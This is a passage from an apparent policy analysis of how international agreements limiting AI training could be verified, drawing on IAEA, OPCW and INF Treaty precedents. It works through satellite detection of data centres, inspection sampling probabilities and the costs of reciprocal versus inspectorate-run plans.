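The IAEA did not have to trust Israel, because inspectors could check for themselves whether the tip was right. In North Korea, the samples came first and raised a question that the pictures helped to answer. In both cases, the agency needed evidence that the informant could not have supplied.

A hypothetical example shows how much a good test can help inspectors judge a tip. Suppose that one in five tips about hidden nuclear sites is right, and that swabs detect uranium at 80 per cent of real sites and give false alarms at 2 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 tips, inspectors would get 160 correct detections and 16 false alarms. A positive result would therefore raise the chance that a tip is right from 20 per cent to about 91 per cent, and a negative result would lower it to about 5 per cent.

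Now suppose the tip concerns a hidden data centre, and the operator has five days to remove the chips. If inspectors find convincing evidence at only 30 per cent of real sites, a negative result lowers the chance that the tip is true from 20 per cent to about 15. The visit would do little to clear the accused state, and the parties would go back to arguing about whether the informant was reliable.

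The wording of an agreement can make tips easier to check. Scher and colleagues would ban any concentration of computing power above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Inspectors who reached a suspect building in time would then only have to find the chips, without proving what the chips had been used for.

### Few states can look for themselves

The United States and China both have large fleets of reconnaissance satellites, so under a bilateral agreement each could check the other's claims. Most members of an inspectorate have nothing comparable, so they cannot tell whether a picture shows what the government that supplied it claims, or know what that government has withheld.

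In Syria, intelligence reached inspectors too late. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that it believed to be a nuclear reactor. The United States did not give its information to the IAEA until April 2008, and Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, protested that inspectors should have had the chance to check it before the attack. When inspectors reached the site that June, Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. They found uranium particles but could no longer examine the original building.

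In 1978, France proposed an international satellite agency that would give every country access to satellite images. A UN expert group suggested building it in stages, starting with a centre to interpret images from other countries' satellites, then adding receiving stations and finally its own satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union, which owned nearly all the reconnaissance satellites, opposed the plan, and the agency was never created.

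Governments did share the means of detection for nuclear tests. The test-ban organisation's network has 337 planned facilities, including sensors for vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. Although the treaty has not entered into force, the network detected North Korea's first test in 2006. Member states can receive the raw data and the organisation's analysis, and they judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion. A small country with a few seismologists can therefore check a superpower's claim, which it could not do if the evidence were a secret photograph.

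Commercial satellites have done part of what France wanted. Doyle reported in the Independent that researchers at King's College London had bought pictures of Yongbyon for £1,500 each and found new construction by comparing images from 1986 and 1990. The IAEA now has its own team of imagery analysts. But satellite companies answer to the governments that license them. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme.

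### What outsiders can see of a data centre

Large data centres are fairly easy to recognise from above once an analyst knows roughly where to look. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three clues: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. A news report led Epoch AI's researchers to Madison County, Mississippi, where they found recently cleared land and buildings that matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

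They then estimate the computing power inside from the cooling equipment. The number and size of the fans give the cooling capacity, and the rest is arithmetic:

*power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*number of chips = power for computing ÷ power needed per chip, including its share of the server and other equipment*

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for computing, enough for about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI judged that one of the site's buildings was operating, partly because an image from August 2026 showed coloured smears left by moving fans. Its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. If the same margin applied to the chips, the site could hold between 58,000 and 113,000 H100-equivalents. The 20,000-chip project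 in the earlier example would fit inside that uncertainty, so a satellite could not replace inspectors who have a list of serial numbers.

Satellite images are better for checking statements about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's announcements. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install, so old images are worth keeping.

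On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the AI computing power deployed worldwide, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, and many smaller ones are missing. Intelligence services can presumably account for more of the world's computing power, though nobody outside them knows how much more.

### Hiding from the satellites

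Small sites are hard to detect even when nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100-equivalents need cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. With 100, the installation fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

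*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state trying to hide a larger site could build underground or pump the heat into a lake. The state could also put the data centre inside a power station, where heavy electrical equipment would attract little attention. Infrared sensors might pick up a building whose temperature barely changes all day, and governments already have methods for detecting underground construction, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Koopmanschap and Barten still cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

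A ban on concealment would help only if the parties defined it carefully. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, and Chinese substations are often indoors. The exception in the 1972 agreements would have protected both, because they are existing building practices. Negotiators could instead require new data centres to keep their cooling equipment visible. They might also adapt the INF rule about opening roofs, so that a state would briefly switch off a declared data centre on request while the other side used satellites to watch it cool.

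### Who holds the other records

Records of electricity, trade and sales can lead inspectors to places that satellites miss.

| Record | What it can reveal | What can defeat it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | A large load that stays constant day and night | Private generators, or a site beside a smelter or cryptocurrency mine | Utilities and the host government |
| Customs data | A sudden rise in imports of chips or parts | Smuggling and domestic chips | The trading countries |
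| Chip sales | How many chips a company should have | Resale and shell companies | Manufacturers and their governments |
| Sales of cooling and other equipment | A data centre that nobody has declared | Purchases spread among many suppliers | Private suppliers |

Neither these records nor satellite pictures show what the chips are computing. Electricity use gives only a rough ceiling on the amount of computation. Epoch AI often cannot even tell which company is renting a data centre. Remote evidence is therefore most useful for choosing where to send inspectors.

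The United States and China would start with different advantages. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so the US government can learn a lot about China's foreign purchases, but less about chips made in China. The Chinese government can read American building permits and air-quality applications online, some of which give the number and size of a data centre's generators. American analysts have fewer such documents for Chinese sites. Each government might therefore think the arrangement favoured the other.

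Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest sharing some of this information through a global monitoring network that would use data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing patterns. Unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another. The test-ban network is an attractive model, but it can detect the tremors from an explosion in neighbouring countries without the cooperation of the state responsible, whereas power records come from the state under suspicion, which could falsify them before the network received them.

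## Getting a finding of violation believed and acted on

Suppose American analysts conclude that China has trained a forbidden AI model at an undeclared site. China's government already knows whether they are right, so the strength of the evidence matters to it mainly because stronger evidence is harder to deny. Congress has to believe the finding before it will fund a response. If the response includes cutting off supplies, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have to believe it too, because their companies make the lithography machines, memory and chips that data centres depend on.

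Under reciprocal inspection, American officers collect the evidence, and Congress is more likely to trust them than a multinational staff. Other countries have reason to doubt these officers, because the United States gains when they punish its rival. Those countries are more likely to believe an international inspectorate. Baker suggests that this is why the IAEA investigates sites that intelligence agencies already know about. Those agencies use secret methods and serve one country, so they may struggle to convince the rest of the world on their own.

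### A bilateral accusation: the 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States began raising the missile with Russia in 2013. According to DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system*, the Obama administration hoped to reach a compromise by not accusing Russia in public. It abandoned this approach in July 2014, when the State Department announced that Russia had broken the ban on missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Outsiders could not check the claim, and Kristensen (2014), in *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, called the violation very serious, "if true".

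The State Department repeated its finding every year until 2018 (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). The United States and Russia met in Geneva in November 2016 under the treaty's procedure but settled nothing. Later reports that Russia had deployed the missile again relied on classified assessments, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Alleged INF Violation Isn't So Clear Cut*. An American official first named the missile publicly in November 2017 (CSIS, *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*).

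A year later Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how the violation worked. Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Neither test was an obvious breach by itself. The case depended on showing that both tests used the same missile, but the United States did not publish the data behind that conclusion.

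Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, complained that the Americans had offered little concrete information. He said they had asked Russia to list all its tests so that they could pick out the suspicious ones, according to The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims*. The United States probably had a good reason to withhold details, since precise dates and places would have revealed what American sensors could detect. But withholding them let Russia present the charge as guesswork.

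The United States shared its intelligence with its NATO allies, and in December 2018 they declared that Russia was in violation. In January 2019, according to The Moscow Times, Russia showed the missile system to foreign military attachés and reporters and said it could not fly far enough for the treaty to cover it. Nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it on the ground, and governments outside the alliance had two incompatible accounts. In February, the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended the treaty and refused to destroy the missiles, and the treaty ended in August.

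A neutral judge might have persuaded more third countries, but it is less clear that one would have persuaded Russia to give up a missile it had spent years developing. The more practical problem was that INF inspections had ended in 2001, so the two sides had no agreed way to test the claim. Better evidence may have come from the war in Ukraine. According to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Says Russia Fired Treaty-Breaking Missile 23 Times*, Ukraine says Russia has fired the 9M729 at it 23 times, which, if confirmed, would contradict what Moscow said about the missile's range.

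Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate in this case. The United States raised the matter about five years after the missile's development began, but Russia needed roughly two more years to finish testing and had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the first accusations. An AI developer could complete twenty consecutive 90-day training runs in five years.

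### An inspectorate's findings: chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and Western threats of military strikes. The OPCW and the UN eliminated Syria's declared stockpile in about a year. Reports of new attacks began in 2014.

*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how states disputed findings of chemical weapons use in Syria. An OPCW fact-finding mission investigated whether chemical weapons had been used, and in 2015 the Security Council created a separate body to identify who had used them. After that body blamed Syrian forces for some of the attacks, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate. The OPCW's Executive Council considered two opposing draft decisions, one blaming Syria for an attack and the other, from Russia and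 Iran, challenging the investigation itself. The council could not agree on a position.

The OPCW's members avoided the veto by voting in their own conference, where no state has one. In June 2018, 82 of them voted to let the organisation itself identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria, over the objections of Russia and others. Two years later, the team set up to do this found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. OPCW staff had never formally accused a member of using chemical weapons until then, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. No member had received that penalty before, but Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it largely symbolic.

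It took seven years from the first reports of renewed attacks to reach a penalty that harmed Syria very little. The delay was partly due to how the fact-finding mission was designed. The OPCW's head had set it up with Syria's consent, and member states had never negotiated its terms of reference. Trapp thinks this left the mission open to charges of bias.

A second OPCW team was checking whether Syria had declared everything. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, but 19 of the 26 problems the team raised were still open in early 2025, according to the OPCW (2025). After rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, the new government opened more sites. Inspectors' visits confirmed that the old authorities had tried to mislead them, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspects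 about 100 more. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The inspectors were right to doubt Syria's declaration, but Syria gave up the weapons because its government fell. The work may now pause for lack of money. The OPCW is missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because the United States has not paid its share (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). A large member can therefore weaken an inspectorate by not paying, without disputing any of its findings.

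Accusations against a great power have led to less action. Wasil notes that the United States concluded in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, but that the OPCW held no official investigation. At Ukraine's request, OPCW teams confirmed that a riot-control agent banned in warfare was present on the battlefield. They did not say who had used it, and Russia accuses Ukraine in turn. In its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government supports a Ukrainian-led effort to identify the perpetrators with OPCW expertise. That effort may produce good evidence, but Ukraine, a party to the war, would be announcing the result.

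### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, the OPCW confirmed in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), although one seems the obvious way to settle these disputes. No state has requested the convention's formal investigation of alleged use either. Governments have instead asked for improvised missions in countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and Britain. The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation on their own.

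Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame great-power patrons, who protect accused states. A patron cannot easily stop the inspection, because that takes 31 of the Executive Council's 41 votes. Blocking action on the result is much easier. The council needs a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, to act, so 14 states can prevent action by voting no or abstaining.

Patrons cannot be the whole explanation. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for a challenge inspection. Trapp reports that governments apparently feared the political risk of requesting one over Syria, and that a botched first attempt could have discredited the procedure. Even an accuser who is right faces a risk. If inspectors find convincing evidence at only 30 per cent of sites where a violation occurred, as in the earlier data centre example, the accuser has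 a 70 per cent chance of a public failure and may have exposed an intelligence source to get the inspection.

The voting rule doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. In 2013 the council ordered the OPCW to inspect any Syrian site that a member identified as part of the weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the inspection unwarranted or the states resolved the matter by consultation. The council had no power to block these inspections, but no state requested one.

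In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that they should have requested an inspection. OPCW teams had visited one of the targets, the Barzah research centre, and their two most recent visits had found nothing inconsistent with the convention. But Syria had about five weeks' warning before the first visit in 2017, and inspectors did not see every area. The reports evidently did not reassure the three governments.

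States do sometimes take milder steps. In March 2026 France joined a formal request for clarification through the Executive Council, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). New START gave each side a quota of visits, so requesting one was not an accusation. An AI agreement could include a few short-notice visits to undeclared locations in its yearly quota, but if a state used them only at sites it suspected, each request would still be an accusation.

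### Counting inspection rights in past treaties

At a two-day event in April 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database to sort 99 verification mechanisms by who carries them out (*Who Watches?*, 2026). The mechanisms come from 31 agreements (Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33) and date from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95 per cent. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other under 53 per cent of mechanisms, bodies created by the treaties carry out 26 per cent, and existing outside bodies carry out 21 per cent.

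Institutions carry out only about a fifth of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters most between adversaries, which is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for it. They count written rights, so a challenge inspection that no state has requested counts as much as a routine visit that inspectors make every month. The sample of 13 is also small, and several mechanisms may come from the same treaty.

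Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored each agreement's verification intensity from 0 to 100. START I scored 58.69, New START 56.84, the INF Treaty 53.74 and the Iran nuclear agreement 48.82. The biological weapons ban, which has no inspections, scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, meaning Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks of each other.

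The ranking depends partly on the weight given to each feature. Wan and colleagues gave a weight of 2 to the number of mechanisms and to depth of access, and 1.5 to automatic triggers and to how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. They gave less weight to independent inspectors and rules protecting satellites. The table compares two hypothetical treaties, with an assumed weight of 1 for each of these last two features.

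| Feature | Weight | Bilateral treaty | Multilateral treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mechanisms | 2 | 80 | 50 |
| Depth of access | 2 | 70 | 60 |
| Automatic triggers | 1.5 | 70 | 60 |
| Life cycle covered | 1.5 | 50 | 60 |
| Independent inspectors | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Satellite rules | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| **Weighted average** | | **64** | **56** |

The bilateral treaty scores higher. If independent inspectors had a weight of 3, however, the multilateral treaty would score higher, with 64 to the bilateral treaty's 53. Someone worried about convincing third countries might reasonably prefer that weighting. Wan and colleagues built an interactive tool that lets readers try different weights with the real treaties.

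A high score also does not mean that a treaty succeeded. The INF Treaty scores well for inspections that had stopped years before the 9M729 dispute, and New START scores well even though its inspections in Russia stopped. States may demand the most intense checks where they trust each other least, so the agreements with the highest scores would be the ones most likely to have problems.

### How often verification has caught cheating

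Baker asks how often nuclear verification has missed a serious violation. He finds no known major failure by the strongest system of each kind: IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, inspections under the INF Treaty and the two START treaties, and the sensor network for nuclear tests, which detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

Weaker systems did worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under ordinary safeguards without the IAEA noticing. But no state is known to have diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under those safeguards, though Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to.

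The strong verification systems have faced few known attempts to cheat. Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating under the three missile treaties, over the 9M729 missile, and only one state, Iran, known to have pursued a weapons programme with the Additional Protocol in force. A system that has caught all three attempts it faced may be excellent, but one that catches only 40 per cent of attempts would do the same about one time in sixteen. Other violations may have stayed secret, though Baker thinks there are probably few of these, because states with nuclear weapons usually want others to know and new governments sometimes reveal old programmes. A government with a secret AI model might have less reason to reveal it.

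### What would count as proof of an AI violation

According to Trapp, for governments to use a technical finding in a legal and political judgement, it must bear directly on the obligation in question and come from accepted methods with known margins of error, and the parties must have agreed how to interpret it. Finding sarin in a shell meets these conditions fairly well, but most evidence about AI training would leave more room for argument.

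| Evidence | What it would suggest | What the accused state could say |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at an undeclared site | The declaration was incomplete | A company misreported or resold them |
| Stored data that does not match its hash | Someone changed the record | A software or hardware fault did it |
| Chip time that the declared work cannot explain | Hidden computing | The estimate was wrong |
| A model better than its declared compute should allow | Hidden training | The developer found a better algorithm |

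The chips would probably be the most persuasive evidence, since inspectors from any country could count them and read their serial numbers. If unmonitored chips were banned, as Scher and colleagues propose, finding them would be enough to show a violation, and the accuser would not have to reveal how it knew where to look.

The parties could also make the inspected state responsible for clearing up doubts. Baker points out that the IAEA can report a state without proving a diversion. Being unable to verify compliance is enough, though in practice the agency usually waits for clearer evidence. An AI agreement might give a state ten days to produce the stored data behind a hash and treat failure as a breach of its duty to cooperate. That finding would be easier to defend than a claim of secret training. But it would be unfair to a state that had honestly lost the data, so the first failure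 might lead to closer monitoring instead of a penalty.

Third countries would want someone other than the accuser to check the analysis. The OPCW sends samples to accredited laboratories that have to pass regular tests. Laboratories that analyze AI training records could qualify similarly, by telling genuine records from ones the examiners had falsified. Several of them could then examine the disputed record in a sealed facility. If American, Chinese and Swiss teams all found the same discrepancy, China or the United States would find it harder to dismiss.

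### Automatic alarms

The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose could make inspections much less embarrassing. If alarms triggered inspections of American and Chinese data centres several times a year, one more inspection would not imply guilt.

The number of false alarms would matter a great deal. If 1,000 data centres each sent one reading a month, and 1 per cent of readings from compliant centres set off an alarm, inspectors would get about 120 false alarms a year. If one centre cheated each year and the sensors had an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, only about one alarm in 150 would be real. A higher alarm threshold might cut false alarms to about one a year, but if it also halved the chance of detection to 40 per cent, the system would miss more cheating than it found. A state that knew the threshold could also keep the readings from its secret work just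 below it.

Wan and colleagues also recommend prioritizing triggers and depth of access. Their scores are not independent evidence for that advice, because they had already given both features extra weight in the scoring.

Alarms would work best at declared data centres, where the parties could install sensors. An undeclared site would have no sensors, so somebody would still have to report it. Satellite images or electricity records might raise an alarm, but people would have to decide which readings counted as unusual, and the accused state would dispute their choice. The nuclear test ban treaty separates detection from inspection for this kind of case. Its sensors send data automatically, but if the treaty entered into force, an on-site inspection would still need 30 of the 51 votes on its executive council.

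An alarm would not have solved the main problem in Syria either, where the OPCW accused the government but Russia blocked stronger action in the Security Council. Governments could make the first response automatic too, for example by suspending chip deliveries to any state that had not admitted inspectors within five days. A supplier could still keep selling, but it would then be breaking its own commitment.

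## Planning inspections of an AI training limit: a worked example

Automatic penalties and trusted laboratories are of little use if inspectors never find the violation. The chance that inspectors find it depends on how many sites they visit and how closely they can look. Both are easiest to quantify with a hypothetical agreement.

In this example two rival states, A and B, agree that nobody on their territory may train an AI model with more than 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 90 days' work for 20,000 chips. The other details are also assumptions, mostly chosen to give round numbers:

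- Each state has a million AI chips in 40 large data centres. An average site has 25,000 chips and could reach the cap in 72 days.
- Each state has declared all 40 sites, and inspectors visited every one the year before to check the lists.
- Sealed devices at each site record the computing, and the operator cannot alter the records.
- Inspectors make 18 routine visits a year to each state, as under New START, and choose the sites at random.
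- A team has ten members and stays for five days.

The boldest assumption is that the sealed devices can be relied on. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round such equipment until engineers substantially improve it. Counting chips and installing cameras is much easier, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start immediately if states let them in.

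### From declaration to report

In January each state hands over a list of its data centres, with floor plans, the serial number of every chip and a summary of every large training run. It then reports each shipment of chips within five days.

Baker suggests that when a team arrives, some inspectors could watch the exits so that nobody can carry chips out of a room before the team reaches it. Others could pick serial numbers from the declared list and ask the operator to produce those chips, then look for extra chips in rooms that supposedly have none. Baker also suggests that a site should have to keep its chips for a minimum period. Otherwise, the operator could always claim that missing chips had left the day before. In the example, the team also checks some chips for tampering and picks computing records at random for testing. On the fifth day, it signs a factual report with its hosts.

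The two plans differ mainly in who handles the information:

| Stage | Reciprocal plan | Inspectorate plan |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A and B exchange lists | Both send their lists to the inspectorate |
| The team | Officials of the rival state | Staff from several countries |
| Between visits | Devices store records until inspectors come | Devices also send a daily signal to headquarters |
| Visit report | Goes to both governments | Goes to the inspected state and the head of the inspectorate |
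| End of the year | Each government reaches its own verdict | The inspectorate publishes a conclusion, and a board votes on any violation |

A and B could agree to exchange daily signals without an inspectorate, but states have seldom done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that, in past treaties, institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

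### The chance of visiting the right site

Suppose *r* of the *N* declared sites are breaking the rules and inspectors visit *n* sites at random, without going to any of them twice. The chance that they reach at least one of the bad sites is

1 − C(*N* − *r*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* sites from *N*. The fraction is the share of those choices that miss every bad site. With one bad site the formula reduces to *n*/*N*, so visiting 18 of 40 sites gives a 45 per cent chance of including the bad one.

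| Declared sites | Bad sites | Visits | Chance of reaching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 18 | 45% |
| 40 | 5 | 18 | 96% |
| 200 | 1 | 18 | 9% |
| 200 | 5 | 18 | 38% |
| 200 | 5 | 74 | 90% |

State A could spread its million chips over 200 sites with 5,000 chips each and split a training run among five of them. Together the five would have as many chips as one of the original sites, but 18 visits would have only a 38 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. Inspectors would need 74 visits to raise that chance to 90 per cent.

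The arithmetic is the same whoever employs the inspectors. The result depends on the inspection quota, which has varied widely among international inspectorates. At the rate of the IAEA's field checks, inspectors would visit each of the 40 data centres about twice a year. At the rate of the OPCW's industry inspections, they would visit only two of the 40, with a 5 per cent chance of finding the one breaking the limit.

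The rule against repeat visits also lets the operator of a site inspected in February know that inspectors will not return until January. Allowing repeat visits would remove that assurance and is probably worthwhile, even though it would lower the chance of inspecting a site where the operator cheats all year from 45 to 37 per cent.

### What inspectors could find inside

Inspectors face the same kind of sampling problem inside a data centre. If the operator has tampered with 1 per cent of the chips, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.95. The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the site, but it rises to about 3,000 if the operator has tampered with only one chip in a thousand and inspectors want the same chance of finding one.

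A company could also break the cap without tampering with any chips, and the evidence would then be in its computing records. Suppose inspectors recognise a forbidden run 40 per cent of the time when they can only count chips and read power meters, and 80 per cent of the time when they can test the training records. Their chance of catching the one bad site in 40 is then 18 per cent without the records and 36 per cent with them. Doubling the number of visits would also raise the chance from 18 to 36 per cent, so a state that wants to keep inspectors away from its records could offer twice as many visits instead.

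The scores from the earlier prisoner's dilemma can be used to estimate roughly how many visits might be enough. In that game, honesty was worth 60 points, and a cheater scored 5 points a month until the other side noticed. With 18 visits a year, inspectors who can revisit sites have a 3.75 per cent chance each month of reaching the site where the violation is. Even if every visit there exposed the violation, cheating would still be worth more than honesty, at about 67 points. Honesty becomes the better choice at 26 visits a year, or 51 if inspectors recognise the violation only half the time. The scores were arbitrary, but the result suggests that a quota that worked for missiles may be too low for training runs that take 72 days.

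### Why the chance is zero at an undeclared site

If A trains the model at a 41st data centre that it never declared, random visits to the 40 declared sites have no chance of finding it, even if inspectors visit all 40 every week. A cheater who understood the formula would therefore look for a hidden building first, and the other side would have to find it through intelligence gathering.

Routine visits can still make it harder to fill that building with chips. Baker gives a formula for the number of chips to check each year:

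*F* × log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

In this formula, *N* is the number of declared chips, *M* is the number needed for a violation, *p* is the desired chance of detection, and *F* is the number of inspections a year. If A secretly moves 20,000 of its million declared chips, inspectors who ask to see 114 chosen at random from the whole list have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. Repeating this every 90 days would mean checking only 456 chips a year.

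However, those 114 chips could be at almost any of the 40 sites, and inspectors would make only 18 visits a year. If A had taken a few hundred chips from every site, the first sample of 300 would almost certainly include a missing one. If A had taken all 20,000 from one site, inspectors would again have a 45 per cent chance of visiting it that year. If A had bought the chips secretly and never listed them, checking the list would not reveal them.

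### What the two plans would cost

Visiting both states 18 times takes 1,800 working days in the field. The IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023. *Safeguards*, an issue of the IAEA's bulletin, gives a core group of about 275 inspectors, while heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350. That averages 41 to 52 field days per inspector, so at the same rate the example needs roughly 40 inspectors.

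The OPCW (2024) proposed spending €23.1 million in 2025 on its inspections programme, which had 103 inspectors. That is about €225,000 per inspector, including travel, equipment and support staff, so forty inspectors would cost about €9 million a year. But the OPCW also planned to spend almost as much on administration, security, meetings and other support as on all its operational work. A new inspectorate with the same balance would need another €9 million a year. A and B could run a reciprocal plan from existing ministries, and the table below treats that support as free, which favours the reciprocal plan.

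Equipment is harder to price because nobody has installed it on this scale. The table assumes that there is one monitoring device for every 100 chips, and that each device costs €10,000 and lasts five years.

Inspections also interrupt computing. Baker assumed in 2023 that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, examining 300 chips would stop a 25,000-chip site for a day. If an hour on one chip is worth €2, each visit would cost the operator €1.2 million.

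| Yearly cost for both states, on these assumptions | Reciprocal plan | Inspectorate plan |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, travel and support | €9 million | €9 million |
| Headquarters and administration | – | €9 million |
| Monitoring devices | €40 million | €40 million |
| Lost computing time | €43 million | €43 million |
| **Total** | **€92 million** | **€101 million** |

Either total is more than the OPCW's whole 2026 budget of €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification (OPCW, 2025). The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) provides €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million. At $30,000 each, though, the two million chips in the example are worth $60 billion, and either plan would cost less than 0.2 per cent of that a year.

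The choice between the two plans changes the total cost by about a tenth, but the technical assumptions could change it far more. If inspectors could take one server of eight chips out of use at a time, the lost computing would cost about €4 million instead of €43 million. If every chip needed its own device at the same price, the equipment would cost €4 billion a year. Designing a cheaper device could probably save governments more money than choosing one kind of inspector over the other.

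Baker's worldwide estimates in 2023 were also fairly reassuring. There were perhaps 100 to 1,000 large data centres, and fewer with advanced AI chips, while the IAEA was making about 2,900 inspections a year. Baker put the production lost to nuclear inspections at about 0.002 per cent of the world economy, and the loss from AI inspections at 0.006 per cent, even on the extreme assumption that AI chips produced everything in the world. Baker called these calculations back-of-the-envelope and assumed that a violation would take at least 10,000 chips a full year. Detecting shorter runs would require more frequent inspections.

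### Finding inspectors who understand AI

Forty people is not many, but some would need skills that AI companies pay extremely well for. The OPCW's 2026 job advertisement *Inspector (P-3)* offers about $8,727 a month, and the OPCW advertised a more senior inspectorate post in 2025 at $10,501. The IAEA's *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)* and *Senior Inspector(P5)* list tax-free salaries plus a cost-of-living allowance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give pay figures for AI engineers.

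| Post | Approximate pay a year |
|---|---|
| OPCW inspector | $105,000 |
| OPCW inspectorate, more senior post | $126,000 |
| IAEA inspector | $107,000 |
| IAEA senior inspector | $157,000 |
| Senior engineer working on leading AI models | $500,000 to $3 million |

The pay gap is a little smaller than it looks, since IAEA salaries are tax-free and come with housing and school allowances. It also affects only part of the team, because technicians can count chips and check seals. If a quarter of the 40 inspectors had to be able to judge a training record, paying those ten $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, less than the downtime from nine visits would cost. Governments could afford this, but they might be unwilling to pay an inspector several times what they pay an ambassador.

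Length of service is another problem. The OPCW normally lets professional staff stay for only seven years, so on average about 15 of its 103 inspectors have to leave each year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this for a brain drain. Member states have loosened the rule twice. The OPCW (2023) allowed up to ten staff at a time to stay for up to three more years. The OPCW (2025) then agreed that up to 20 posts could go to former staff, normally after a three-year break, and will review that decision in 2027.

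A time limit on inspectors' service makes more sense for AI than for chemistry. AI changes so quickly that an engineer who left industry seven years ago might not recognise current training methods. Frequent turnover would keep the team up to date, but it would also regularly send people who have seen both states' data centres back to competing companies.

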